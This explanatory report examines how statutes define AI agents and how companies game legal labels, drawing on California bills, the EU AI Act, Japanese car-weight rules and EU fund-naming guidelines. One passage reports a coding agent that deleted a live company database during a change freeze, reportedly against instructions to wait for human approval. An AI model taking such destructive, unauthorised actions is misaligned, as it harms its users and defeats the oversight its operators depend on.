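# Legal definitions of autonomous AI agents and the gaming of labels

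## What a legal definition does and how labels are gamed

The legal definition of an AI agent in a statute or regulation determines which systems its rules cover. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps and acts through tools or accounts with limited human direction. For example, an agent might search for flights, compare prices and pay for a ticket with its user's card, whereas an ordinary chatbot would only list flights. Legislators who want to put duties on agents, or on high-risk AI (AI that carries heavier legal duties because of the decisions or settings in which people use it), have to define them. Companies then have a reason to care whether the definition covers their products. Some change the product, while others engage in what is called label gaming in this report, changing only the product's description or a trivial feature without changing its real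 function.

A legal definition helps determine whether a law applies. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1106* (2026), a California legislative analysis of a bill to define agentic AI, explains that businesses have to be able to tell whether a law covers them because their compliance obligations and liability can depend on the answer. Many laws can also share one definition. California's statutory definition of artificial intelligence took effect in January 2025, and eighteen months later the committee's staff counted it in 13 sections of the state's codes. A company that successfully argued that its product fell outside that definition would avoid all 13 sections at once.

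Meeting a legal definition usually brings duties and penalties, but it can also bring something a company wants. If a city allowed only fully autonomous delivery robots on its pavements, every maker of a remote-controlled robot would have a reason to call it autonomous.

Whoever controls the facts a definition depends on can decide whether the law applies, and very often that is the company the law is aimed at. In September 2026 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed a law that forbids employers to rely only on AI when they discipline or dismiss someone, one of several worker protections announced in the Governor of California's *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026). Whether an employer relies "only" on AI depends on facts the employer controls, such as whether a manager looks at the AI's recommendation, how long the manager spends on it, and what happens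 to a manager who disagrees. An employer whose managers review each case can produce much the same paperwork as one whose managers just click "confirm".

### What makes a system an agent

Osmond and Jego (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, surveyed eleven regulatory instruments and policy frameworks and found no widely adopted, binding legal definition of agentic AI. Existing laws mostly cover agents through broader terms such as "AI system". The nearest thing to a shared vocabulary comes from the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, which reviewed the academic definitions in February 2026 and distinguished "AI agents" from "agentic AI". In the wording that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes, AI agents sense their surroundings and act on them "with a degree of autonomy", using tools as needed to reach specific goals and adjusting as circumstances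 change. Agentic AI generally means several coordinated agents that divide up tasks and work together on complex objectives over long periods, in less predictable settings and with minimal human supervision.

The distinction describes systems reasonably well, but it would make a poor legal boundary. A rule that covered only "agentic AI" in the OECD's sense would leave out a single agent with very wide powers. Osmond and Jego make this criticism of guidance from the European Data Protection Supervisor, the EU institutions' privacy watchdog, which reserves the term "agentic AI" for a system that directs several sub-agents. They argue that a single system with tools and a goal already carries the distinctive risk, and that a rule written for the more elaborate kind gives the simpler kind a safe harbour. The California committee's staff avoided the problem by writing "one or more agents" in the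 definition they sketched.

A language model alone takes in text and produces text. To turn it into an agent, a developer writes a program that runs it in a loop. The model produces a next step, the program carries out that step with a tool (a web search, a database query, an email account), and the result goes back to the model as new text, from which it produces another step. What the agent can do depends on which tools the developer has connected, what permissions those tools carry, and whether the program stops for a person's approval. Osmond and Jego therefore say that a state-of-the-art model that only generates text has no agency at all, while a smaller, older model in a loop with permission to write to a database is highly agentic.

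Suppose an insurer uses one model in its claims office. With no tools, the model summarises whatever claim a clerk pastes in. With read access to the claims database, it can look up the policy and recommend a payment. If it also has access to the payments system, but the software requires a clerk to approve each transfer, it prepares payments. If somebody at the insurer then switches off the approval rule, it pays claims. The model is identical in all four cases, and the last change might take an administrator a few seconds.

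The Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group, treats agency as a matter of degree. It wrote to the California committee about the bill, saying that experts and developers describe agentic systems as showing one or more hallmarks of agency "to varying degrees". California's own definition of AI also refers to a system that varies in its level of autonomy. Osmond and Jego disagree, because they see a single pass through a model and a continuous loop with tools as structurally different. They are right about that difference, and a regulator who thinks only in levels will miss it. But the insurer's example suggests that autonomy still varies by degree among systems that have the loop. The number of tools, the breadth of the permissions and the frequency of approval can all change by small increments, so some products will fall just on either side of any line a legislature draws.

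Configuration also matters because the developer (the company that builds a system) may not be the one that configures it. A deployer, the organisation that uses the system, can take a model whose weights anyone may download, wrap it in a loop and connect it to a live database. Osmond and Jego argue that the EU's AI Act offers no clear way to assign liability for what the combined system then does. Each party can also describe its role in a way that is true but convenient, the developer by saying that it never shipped an agent and the deployer by saying that it never built a model.

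Approval steps need careful checking because a company can instruct an agent to wait for approval without restricting its permissions to enforce this. In 2025 the software entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was trying out a coding agent from Replit when it deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. It did so during a declared freeze on changes and, reportedly, against explicit instructions to wait for human approval. The account, which the California committee quotes from *Fortune*, rests on Lemkin's social media posts and partly on the agent's own answers when questioned. Those answers are weak evidence of why the agent deleted the data, but the deletion itself is better evidence that it had the access to do so, whatever its instructions were. A compliance document that described this arrangement as "human approval required" would have been wrong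 about the system, because the requirement was only in the instructions.

### Tests of name and tests of function

Legal tests for coverage are broadly either nominal, depending on what somebody calls a product or says it is for, or functional, depending on what a system can do, does or causes. A rule for "products marketed as AI agents" would be a crude nominal test. The EU AI Act relies on a more careful version, the "intended purpose", which is the use for which the provider (the EU's word for the developer) says the system is meant. Nominal tests are easy to apply because an inspector can read the brochure and the manual, but the company writes both and can therefore influence whether its product is covered.

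Statutes use three kinds of functional test:

- A capability test looks at the system's powers, such as whether it can run code, spend money or log in to accounts. California's SB 1106, the bill that the committee was analysing, would take this route.
- A part-in-a-decision test looks at how much the system contributes to a decision about a person. The new California rule on dismissals is one.
- An actual-use test looks at what an organisation really does with the system, including uses that its maker never had in mind.

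Real statutes mix these tests. California law already requires an inventory of the "high-risk automated decision systems" that state agencies use. It covers systems used to assist or replace discretionary decisions that have a legal or "similarly significant" effect on people, such as decisions on housing, credit, employment or health care. Coverage therefore depends on both the system's part in a decision and its actual use. Scoring software that is covered when used for such decisions would not be covered if an agency used it to rank paint suppliers' brochures by readability. The underlying definition of an automated decision system also excludes certain types of product, including spam filters, calculators and databases, which brings back a little of the nominal test. A vendor might use that list to argue that its scoring tool is really a database with some extra features, though a court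 would presumably look at what the tool did.

Functional tests are harder to apply. The committee's staff wanted a definition that businesses and courts could use without parsing "highly technical questions about system design". They also wrote that a definition lasts longer if it depends on what a system does rather than its technical means. These aims can conflict, because finding out what a system does may require logs, permission settings and access to the running product. A company also still controls the facts under a functional test, because it decides how to configure its system. But to get out of the category, it has to change permissions and workflows, which is usually harder than changing how it describes the product.

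A dispute over names in autumn 2026 shows that changing a label does little to a functional definition. On 29 September President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence", or SI, instead of "artificial intelligence". Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, traced the idea to a speech at the UN General Assembly about a week earlier, in which Trump argued that "artificial" made the technology sound fake. Trump then asked his Truth Social followers to choose between "super" and "superior" intelligence, and "super" took 65% of more than 50,000 votes. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presented the order as replacing the old term.

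Newsom answered the next day with his own executive order. California's agencies will keep using the term "artificial intelligence", "notwithstanding any rebranded or different terminology used by the federal ..." (quoted in Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). His stated reason was that a new name neither reduces the technology's risks nor improves its regulation (Carrasco, 2026, *Gavin Newsom desafía a Trump*).

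Neither order appears to have changed which products any statute covers. The federal order applies to letters, websites, reports and other non-statutory documents. It defines super intelligence as what federal statute already counts as AI: a machine-based system that can, for objectives set by humans, "make predictions, recommendations, or decisions influencing real or virtual environments". This definition depends on what a system can do, so changing the term does not change which systems it covers. In *AI by any other name?*, a lawyer's reading of the order, Dickey calls the immediate change linguistic and notes that nobody has to rewrite existing regulations or contracts. California's legislature had already defined artificial intelligence in 2024, before the governor's office advertised its order as one "to actually define" it. The governor's order sets the terms state agencies use but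 does not amend a statute. Federal agencies have been inconsistent in their own terms. Giella found a State Department page that announces a "flagship effort on Super Intelligence" and then uses "AI" four times further down.

The renaming could still matter in business documents and in Congress. Contracts, vendor questionnaires and company policies still use "AI", as Dickey points out, and the two vocabularies may not match in every setting. If a buyer asks vendors whether their product "uses AI" without defining the term, the test is nominal, and a vendor of "SI" could answer no. In Washington, Trump gave his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to propose a statutory definition of super intelligence and possible changes to the laws that now refer to AI. In the industry, superintelligence usually means an intellect beyond human abilities, and Representative Ted Lieu of California has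 said that Congress will reserve the term for frontier models at or near that level. If legislators put the new word into existing statutes with its industry meaning, those laws could stop covering software that screens job applicants or scores borrowers.

### Under-labeling, over-labeling and redesign

Suppose a vendor sells the insurer's claims software. The vendor calls it an "autonomous agent" that settles claims overnight on its sales page, but "decision support" for claims clerks in its compliance file. If the software pays claims without anyone looking at them, the compliance file is under-labeling, which means describing a system as less autonomous or less consequential than it is, usually to escape duties. If clerks read every claim and decide the amount, the sales page is over-labeling, which means describing a system as more autonomous or capable than it is, usually to win customers,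 investors or a legal privilege. Tesla is the best-known company to have used two descriptions of this kind. It sold buyers "Full Self-Driving" and told regulators it was driver assistance.

Both descriptions could also be accurate. The vendor may ship the product with the approval rule switched on, write its compliance file about that version, and show customers how to switch the rule off. In that case, the descriptions aren't enough to classify the product, and one would also have to know which setting the insurers actually use, what share of claims a clerk opens before payment, and how often a clerk changes the result.

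Under a nominal test, the vendor's compliance file could settle whether the definition applies. Under a functional test, the file is only evidence, as is the sales page, which may describe more accurately what customers are getting. Over-labeling, in which a vendor exaggerates its product's autonomy, calls for a different response. It usually harms the people who believed the vendor, and rules against false claims can deal with that unless some legal privilege depends on the exaggeration.

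Now suppose the vendor changes the software by removing its permission to send payments, so that a clerk has to open each claim and enter the amount. This is redesign, a real change to a system that moves it out of a legal category. The vendor escapes the duties just as it would by rewriting the file, and its motive may be no better, but the legislature has little reason to object. If it put duties on unattended claims systems because it worried about people being wrongly refused, a clerk who reads each claim may be what it wanted. Duties of this kind serve partly to discourage a risky configuration, and some companies will respond by giving it up.

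Adding a trivial feature to change a product's legal label is still label gaming, even though the vendor has changed the code. For example, a vendor might add an "approve all" button, which a clerk presses at five o'clock to release four hundred payments. A person is now formally part of every decision, but the claims have the same outcomes as before.

Harder cases arise where the legal line has little to do with the harm. Under a rule that covered only several coordinated agents, the vendor could merge its agents into one that had all their tools and permissions. This would take real engineering work, but claimants would face the same risk as before. Osmond and Jego argue that an agent's risk lies in its system prompt (the standing instructions its developer gives it), its tool permissions, the code that runs the loop, and the sandboxing that isolates it from other systems. If they are right,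 a line drawn at the permission to pay claims would work better than one drawn at the number of agents, because a vendor would have to give up that permission to escape the rule.

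## When relabeling pays, and what companies do at category lines

A company whose product falls under a costly legal definition can comply, redesign the product or relabel it. Its choice depends largely on what each option costs, including the risk of a fine and the sales lost by changing the description. A small model with invented figures illustrates this. Researchers have also measured what Japanese carmakers and European investment funds did at comparable legal lines.

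### An illustrative model

Suppose a new law puts duties on AI agents, and that testing, record-keeping and audits would cost a vendor like the one that sells claims software to insurers D = $400,000. Rewriting its compliance file so that the product no longer looks like an agent would cost c = $20,000, mostly in lawyers' fees. Changing the software so that it really is no longer an agent would cost r = $250,000. The regulator has a probability p of catching a vendor that relabels, and the fine is F = $1 million.

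The expected cost of under-labeling is c + pF. If p is 0.05, this comes to $20,000 + $50,000 = $70,000, much less than either alternative, and the vendor relabels. If p is 0.3, it comes to $320,000, and redesign is cheaper. Relabeling and redesign cost the same at p = 0.23, where c + pF equals r. A regulator that raised its detection rate from 5% to 20% would therefore collect more fines without changing what this vendor does. If detection stayed at 5%, the fine would have to exceed $4.6 million to make redesign cheaper. A penalty of $500, the amount in California's SB 947, would barely affect the vendor's choice unless the state could collect it many times over.

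So far the vendor has described its product one way to the regulator and another way to customers, and it still advertises an "autonomous agent" on its sales page. Let M be the profit it earns from using that term, say $500,000. If the vendor has to give customers and regulators the same description, relabeling means losing M on top of its other costs. Redesign also means losing M, because the vendor can no longer sell the changed product as an agent. Compliance is then the cheapest option, even though the regulator still catches only one relabeler in twenty.

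| Option | p = 0.05 | p = 0.3 | p = 0.05, same description for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comply | $400,000 | $400,000 | $400,000 |
| Redesign | $250,000 | $250,000 | $750,000 |
| Relabel | $70,000 | $320,000 | $570,000 |

With these figures, a rule requiring one description for everyone makes compliance the best choice whenever M is above $330,000. The rule is also fairly easy to check, since anyone can compare a sales page with a compliance file. But it works only if customers want agents. If the word "agent" went out of fashion, M would shrink and the vendor would go back to relabeling. If customers came to fear agents, M would be negative, and under-labeling would please them and save the vendor the cost of the duties.

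The model leaves out several factors. A vendor that is caught will usually have to comply as well as pay the fine, and adding that cost lowers the detection rate at which the vendor switches to redesign from 23% to about 16%. Duties tend to recur every year, whereas a vendor pays for a redesign once, so redesign looks better over a longer period. Redesign may also make the product worse and reduce sales. The chance of detection varies with how crude the new description is and whether a rival or former employee complains. Some managers would not mislead a regulator even to save money, and others don't know whether the law covers their product. The model also counts only the vendor's costs and leaves out the people whose claims the software refuses.

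### Japanese cars and the weight steps

Japan's fuel-economy targets fall in steps as cars get heavier. Suppose cars below 1,300 kg have to travel 18 km on a litre of fuel and heavier cars only 16 km. A 1,290 kg car that travels 17 km fails. Its maker can improve the engine, which is expensive, or add just over 10 kg and pass.

Ito and Sallee (2018), in *The Economics of Attribute-Based Regulation*, used bunching analysis to look for signs that carmakers had added weight for this reason. If only engineering and customers' tastes decide weight, the number of cars at each weight should vary fairly smoothly. A pile-up just above each step suggests that makers added weight to cross it. They found large distortions of this kind and concluded that vehicle weight had increased in response to the regulation.

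The extra weight was real, so the carmakers were not misdescribing their cars. But it did not serve the rule's purpose, and heavier cars generally burn more fuel. Ito and Sallee call weight a "secondary attribute", one that affects compliance but is not the regulation's intended target. An AI law could easily create secondary attributes too, for example by giving lighter duties to systems with more approval steps.

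Removing the secondary attribute can raise compliance costs. Ito and Sallee found that a single flat target for all cars cost more to comply with than the weight-based rule. Once makers who beat the target could sell credits to those who missed it, the flat target became the better policy, and the weight-based rule was twice as costly. If a legislature replaces a graduated rule for AI with one uniform line, small vendors might similarly have to pay for duties designed with large ones in mind.

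Dividing the duties into smaller steps can also make relabeling unprofitable. In the model, a vendor saves $400,000 by leaving the category. If the law divided the same duties into eight steps of $50,000, a vendor just above one of the steps would not spend $70,000 to slip below it. A bolder vendor could still describe its product as several steps lower, although a larger misdescription is presumably easier to spot. More steps also create more places where products can bunch.

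### European funds and their categories

Investment funds are a closer comparison, because a manager can change how a fund is described overnight without changing its holdings. Since March 2021, the EU's Sustainable Finance Disclosure Regulation (SFDR) has required fund managers to explain how they treat sustainability. Managers classify their own funds under its articles. Article 9 is for funds with a sustainable investment objective, Article 8 is for funds that promote environmental or social characteristics, and Article 6 is for the rest. The articles specify what managers must disclose, but managers soon advertised them as marks of quality.

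In 2022 ESMA, the EU's financial markets regulator, drew attention to a strict reading of Article 9, under which an Article 9 fund could hold only sustainable investments, apart from cash and hedging. Between the end of September 2022 and early January 2023, 307 funds then moved from Article 9 to Article 8, according to data from the research firm Morningstar in *SFDR Article 8 and Article 9 Funds* (Bioy, Wang and Carabia, 2023). These funds held €175 billion, or 40% of the assets in the Article 9 category. Only 20 funds moved from Article 8 to Article 9.

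Many of the funds that moved tracked a climate index. Some of their managers said that these indexes were not designed to contain only sustainable investments as the SFDR defines them, and that the funds would return to Article 9 if regulators declared that the indexes qualified. So these managers expected to change the funds' category without changing their portfolios.

In *The Effects of Regulating Greenwashing*, Allcott, Egan and colleagues (2026) compared funds that switched category with funds that didn't, before and after the switch. They found little effect on the money flowing in or out, and the sustainability of the portfolios did not materially change either. So the switch was very nearly a pure change of label. It was hardly gaming, though, because the managers gave up a claim that their funds could not support under the stricter reading, which made the label more accurate.

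Other research finds that investors want sustainable funds, and Allcott and colleagues give two reasons why investors were nonetheless indifferent to the categories. First, investors could already tell a good deal from funds' names and mandates. Before the regulation, 86% of what became Article 9 funds had a sustainability mandate, against 0.3% of Article 6 funds. Second, many funds stated their article number with little or no explanation. When investors built portfolios in an experiment, the number alone made little difference to their choices, but adding a plain definition of each category had a much larger effect. Several earlier studies had credited the higher categories with attracting money. Allcott and colleagues answer that these funds were already attracting more before the categories existed, which seems a good reason to doubt that the categories caused the difference.

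In the model, M was close to zero for an article number but not for words in a fund's name. ESMA's *Fund names* (2025) examined 1,554 cases between 2016 and 2024 in which a fund added a term related to ESG (environmental, social and governance matters). Over the following year, these funds took in extra money worth 8.9% of their assets, and those that added an environmental word took in 16%. Social, governance and "sustainable" words had no consistent effect. ESMA controlled for each fund's carbon intensity and ESG rating to isolate the effect of the name, but a marketing campaign launched alongside a new name could account for some of the increase. For a fund with €100 million and a yearly fee of 1%, an extra 8.9% would bring in about €89,000 a year in fees.

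### What funds did when ESMA regulated their names

In May 2024 ESMA published guidelines that tied such words to a fund's holdings. A fund with an ESG term in its name should use at least 80% of its investments to meet its stated environmental, social or sustainability aims. A fund that uses environmental words must also exclude companies that earn more than 1% of their revenue from coal, 10% from oil or 50% from gas. A fund that uses "sustainable" should meet both conditions and put at least half of its money in sustainable investments. Existing funds had until 21 May 2025 to comply.

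A manager whose fund fell short could change the fund's name, its investment policy, or both. ESMA (2025) collected the notices that the 25 largest EU managers sent to shareholders about the guidelines. The notices covered 924 funds, of which 600 changed their name and 530 changed their investment policy. About a third of the renamed funds also changed their policy, so roughly 400 changed only their name.

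Most of the renamed funds made weaker ESG claims in their new names. ESMA (2026), in slides on the same study, reported that 365 funds removed every ESG term. Another fifth of the renamed funds moved to a term with looser conditions, and 104 funds replaced "Sustainable" with "ESG". That swap freed a fund from having to hold half its money in sustainable investments, but let it keep a word that investors recognise. Almost half of the funds that dropped all ESG terms added "Screened", "Select", "Scored", "Advanced" or "Committed", for which the guidelines set no conditions. The German campaign group Finanzwende accused 674 funds of using new names to get around the climate rules. ESMA wrote that the new words could be a problem if they are meant to signal ESG features, and said it would keep watching them.

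Vendors would probably respond the same way to an AI law that listed the words "agent" and "agentic", by switching to "copilot" or "autopilot". Such renaming undermines the fund rule less than it would most AI rules. The fund rule protects investors from a misleading name, so a fund that drops the name has complied, and an investor who wants to avoid oil companies is less likely to buy it by mistake. But a person whose insurance claim is refused by an AI agent gains nothing when the vendor starts calling the agent a workflow tool.

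The changes of investment policy look more substantial. In 475 cases the manager added explicit exclusions, mostly of fossil fuel companies. As ESMA acknowledges, some managers may already have been applying such exclusions without writing them down, so the changes probably overstate how much the funds changed. Even those managers gave up some freedom to change the practice later, because an investment policy is binding and supervisors check holdings against it.

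Fund holdings are better evidence. Among some 4,000 funds with ESG terms in their names, those with environmental or sustainability words held €17.4 billion in companies that breached the fossil fuel limits. Renaming funds, with no shares sold, cut that figure to €5.9 billion. The funds that kept their ESG terms also reduced their fossil fuel holdings by more than 40%, or about €5 billion, after April 2024, while funds that dropped the terms reduced theirs by only about €500 million. ESMA takes this as a sign that the guidelines made portfolios greener. They may have, but the decline appears to have begun before the final guidelines, and part of the gap arose because investors were withdrawing money from the funds that kept the terms. The evidence that names became more accurate is stronger.

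Morningstar's figures also suggest that most renamed funds changed little else. Morningstar Sustainalytics estimated that at least 880 of 4,570 funds had changed their names by mid-May 2025. Of these, 508 dropped ESG terms, 304 swapped one for another and 68 added one. *Esma ESG rules prompt fund name changes* (Mitra, 2025) reports that Morningstar's analysts examined 132 funds more closely and found most strategies intact.

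ESMA's study also offers a partial test of the model. A fund was about two percentage points more likely to change its name for each extra percent of its assets in excluded companies, which it would have had to sell to keep its name. One would expect this if managers compare r with the cost of a new name. Managers based in the United States were about 65% more likely to rename a fund with fossil fuel holdings than comparable managers based in the EU, but the two groups behaved alike when a fund had no such holdings. ESMA suggests that hostility to ESG investing in the United States played a part. If so, those managers gave up the word more readily because it was worth less to them.

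The EU is now replacing its categories. In November 2026 the Council and the European Parliament provisionally agreed on three new ones, "sustainable", "transition" and "ESG basics", according to Sustainability Online's *EU reaches agreement on new sustainability disclosure rules for financial products* (2026). According to Haberler's *AB, finansal ürünler için üç sürdürülebilirlik kategorisinde anlaştı* (2026), at least 70% of a product's investments will have to match its category's strategy, and the rules will apply two years after publication, so not before late 2028. A manager who wants a category will then have to meet a test of what the product holds, and Article 8 never clearly set such a test.

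Eurosif (2026), a sustainable finance association, found two weak points in the parliamentary committee's draft that September, and both would carry over easily to AI. The draft let certain funds opt out if managers sold them only to professional investors. Eurosif regretted the opt-out but insisted that, if it stayed, these funds must not use sustainability terms in their names or marketing. Without that condition, a manager could escape the duties and still use those terms to sell the fund. The draft would also have let funds in the transition category hold companies that were expanding in fossil fuels, provided that the companies put at least 20% of their capital spending into activities on the EU's official green list and planned to cut emissions. The committee had added safeguards, including a requirement to spend more on green activities than on fossil fuel expansion. Eurosif still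 doubted that the test could distinguish a company that was changing its business from one that had made a few green investments.

### Where a line is hard to cross

Tax lawyers have long dealt with this problem. Weisbach (2000), in *An Efficiency Analysis of the Line Drawing in the Tax Law*, points out that tax law constantly separates economically similar activities, such as debt and equity, or employees and independent contractors. Policymakers can usually move the boundary, but they cannot abolish the categories or tax them all alike. Where they put the boundary therefore affects how much effort people waste getting to the lower-taxed side.

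Legal lines therefore belong where substitution is hard. A tax line between equity and debt will mostly produce rewritten contracts if companies can turn equity into debt while leaving everyone's payments much as they were. When crossing a line means giving up something they value, most companies will stay where they are and pay. Weight was a poor place for a line in Japan because adding weight costs little. The permission to pay claims is a better place because a vendor that removes that permission loses what its customers were paying for.

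### Thresholds of computing power and revenue

Some AI laws already use numerical thresholds, although these target developers of the most powerful models and not agents as such. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The presumption is rebuttable, so a developer can argue that its model lacks the capabilities in question. California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations and puts its heaviest duties on developers that also had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses the same revenue figure.

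Training compute has advantages as a legal line. Caputo (2025) explains that regulators can see which companies are scaling up by tracking the resources they need, and can predict roughly what a training run will produce from "scaling laws", the observed relation between a model's inputs and its performance. In Weisbach's terms, substitution was hard, because a developer that wanted a leading model needed the computing power and could not easily hide thousands of chips or the electricity bill.

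Substitution has since become easier. In early 2025, Caputo saw growing evidence that larger pretraining runs were ceasing to be the main source of progress, with serious consequences for rules that assumed they would remain so. A developer can now gain performance by letting a model reason for longer each time someone uses it, and that extra computation doesn't count toward a training-compute threshold. A model trained with 9 × 10^24 operations stays below the threshold for the EU's presumption however long it reasons, though the European Commission can still designate it on other grounds. A developer can also train a small model on the outputs of a large one and argue that only the small model's training run counts. SB 53 closes part of this gap by including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning in the total.

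For most agents, training compute is the wrong measure. The insurer's model had the same training compute whether it was summarising claims or paying them, and a company that builds an agent on somebody else's model may do no training at all.

The number also goes out of date, and governments differ in how easily they can change it. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, notes that the European Commission can amend the EU threshold by delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation. It adds that the AI Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models rather than by a fixed figure. SB 53 requires only a yearly review. The state's Department of Technology recommends updates to the law (California Governor's Office, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry*, 2025), but the legislature would still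 have to act on them.

Revenue is harder to game than compute because a company that understates it to a regulator has to explain the figure to its investors, auditors and tax authorities, and most AI companies would like investors to see more revenue. Having to give everyone a single description changes the result in the model for the same reason. The obvious workaround is to split the business in two, but SB 53 counts affiliates' revenue together. Companies could still shift income from one year to the next, or let a partner sell the product and record the sales, but few would hold a business below $500 million for long just to avoid publishing a safety framework.

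Revenue is a poor measure of danger. A new laboratory with billions of dollars from investors and hardly any customers could train a leading model and stay below the revenue threshold without gaming anything. SB 53's heaviest duties apply only to developers above both the compute and revenue thresholds, so a developer avoids them by staying under either one.

### Regulating companies instead of models

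Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that laws on frontier AI should cover large AI developers rather than particular models or their uses. SB 53 partly does this by singling out large frontier developers, but its coverage still depends on a model above a compute threshold. An entity-based statute could instead use a characteristic of the company, such as its total spending on AI development.

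Placing duties on the company has clear advantages as a defence against label gaming. A developer can give a model a new name, split one training run into three, or move computing power from training to use, and it will still be the same company with the same accounts. The duties would also cover models that the company uses internally and never sells, which may have no product description to check. In the formal model, r becomes very large, because a large developer can leave the category only by shrinking or breaking itself up.

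The most obvious objection is that a company's size doesn't always match the danger of its systems. A small company might build something dangerous cheaply, particularly by adapting a model that a larger one has published, and a company-based rule would miss it. The rule could also burden a large developer whose systems are harmless. Ball and Ramakrishnan's case is strongest while the most capable systems remain very expensive to build, and it weakens as costs fall. Developers could also game corporate boundaries by placing risky work in a separately owned laboratory that they fund but don't control on paper. A statute would need a wide definition of affiliates to cover that arrangement.

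The Center for Data Innovation instead wants Congress to have the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation develop, in consultation with the private sector, an updatable definition based on the capabilities that matter for the risks in question. This definition would cover a small company with a dangerous model. However, someone would have to measure capabilities, which is more work than reading a company's accounts and gives developers more to dispute. A legislature could use both company size and capability, putting general duties such as incident reporting on large developers and adding duties for any system that meets a capability threshold, whoever built it.

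Even the combination would miss much of what happens with agents. The insurer whose administrator switched off the approval rule isn't an AI developer of any size, and the change required no training compute. A duty on the model's developer would affect that administrator only indirectly, for example by making the developer ship the software with an approval rule that customers could not switch off.

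## Definitions based on what a system can do

A law that covered any software able to pay insurance claims would apply directly to the insurer, whichever company trained the model and whatever the vendor called the product. Choosing which capabilities to name is difficult, because a vendor can often remove a capability that the law mentions and keep the one that matters to the people affected.

### The electronic agent of 2000

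American law has had a definition of a software agent since the Electronic Signatures in Global and National Commerce Act (E-SIGN) of 2000. Under E-SIGN, a court may not refuse to enforce a contract solely because an "electronic agent" took part in forming it, as long as the agent's action is legally attributable to the person bound by the contract.

The U.S. Code defines an electronic agent as a computer program or other automated means used "independently" to start an action or respond to a record, "in whole or in part without review or action by an individual" at the time. The definition doesn't require AI, planning or several steps. A web shop's checkout page that accepts an order without anyone reviewing it is an electronic agent, and so is the insurer's claims software once the administrator has switched off the approval rule.

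Because the definition depends on whether a person steps in at the moment of the action, a token approval may not be enough to escape it. If a clerk presses "approve all" on four hundred claims, a person has acted but nobody has reviewed the claims, and the words "in part" arguably cover that. Vendors have little reason to avoid the definition, since it imposes no duties and the status helps make their contracts enforceable. The lack of duties also let Congress draw the definition very broadly. If a legislature attached testing and audit requirements to the same words, it would be regulating nearly every online shop.

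### The EU's definition of an AI system

The EU AI Act covers agents but does not define the word. Under Article 3(1), an AI system runs on machines, works with "varying levels of autonomy" and may adapt after deployment. It must also infer from its input how to produce outputs, such as recommendations or decisions, that can influence a physical or virtual environment. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) divide this definition into seven elements. The Commission approved a draft in February 2025 and adopted the guidelines in July. They are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

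Under the guidelines, a system lacks autonomy only if people operate it entirely by hand. A system that produces a recommendation nobody specified exactly is independent enough to qualify, even if someone types in the input. All four configurations of the insurer's model therefore qualify, including the one that only summarises claims, and a vendor would not change that by adding an approval step. Adaptiveness matters even less, because the Act says only that a system "may" have it.

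The inference requirement excludes more software, including any that runs only on rules written by people, so a vendor might call its product a "rules engine". That wouldn't work for an agent built on a language model, because the model learned its behaviour from data. Vendors of older kinds of software might have a better argument. The guidelines exclude systems that speed up or approximate established optimisation methods, and they give linear and logistic regression as examples. Lenders have long used logistic regression to score borrowers, so a vendor of scoring software could cite this passage. The argument might well fail, since the passage is about optimisation and the guidelines warn against applying the definition mechanically.

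Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Agents Under EU Law* that the AI Act deliberately leaves "agent" undefined because the legislature wanted a functional definition that it would not have to update for each new way of building AI. They find that an agent satisfies every element of Article 3(1), where the words about influencing environments cover its power to change things outside itself. The European Commission takes the same view in *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, while acknowledging that people use "AI agent" for different kinds of product.

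Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU Commission's preliminary views on AI agents raise legal applicability question*, reported that the lawmaker Sergey Lagodinsky had asked the Commission to clarify its position, warning that the definition might not capture agents' autonomous actions. In April 2026 the EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said that the Act covers agents as "mainly" having elements of general-purpose AI systems, according to Bertuzzi (2026). The definition does seem to capture such actions, because a system that infers which payment to make and then makes it is producing decisions that influence an environment. Lagodinsky's concern is stronger when applied to what coverage achieves, because most of the Act's heavier duties for AI systems depend on a further classification as high-risk. Companies therefore have more reason to game that classification than the definition in Article 3(1).

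The European Commission says that a general-purpose model's level of autonomy or its use of tools can be decisive when it designates the model as posing systemic risk. A developer could respond by releasing its model without tools and leaving customers to connect them. The product would look less autonomous, but customers could still build the same agents.

### California's SB 1106, version by version

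California came closer to defining agents by name with SB 1106, a bill by Senator Christopher Cabaldon, though the bill would have attached few duties to its definition. The Office of Emergency Services would have had to include agentic AI in its recommendations on threats to critical infrastructure, and a July amendment would have added agentic AI to the state's inventory of high-risk decision systems. The definition's wording mattered mostly because later laws might have borrowed it, as other laws had borrowed California's definition of AI.

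The June 2026 text covered only "stochastic" AI, meaning AI whose outputs depend partly on chance, and only if it had all of three capabilities:

- It could pursue multistep or abstract objectives by breaking them into tasks or delegating them.
- It could carry out actions, such as running code, using outside tools, making purchases or logging in to accounts.
- It could get outside its own network or shell, or the user's. (A shell is a program that passes commands to a computer's operating system.)

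Vendors could easily have avoided the definition because it covered only "stochastic" systems. A language model usually picks each fragment of text partly at random, but a developer can set it to always pick the most probable one. The agent would do much the same work, and the vendor could call it deterministic. The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP) objected that "stochastic" described today's language models and would exempt other agents that were just as risky. Enforcement agencies would also have had to establish how stochastic a system was before any duty applied.

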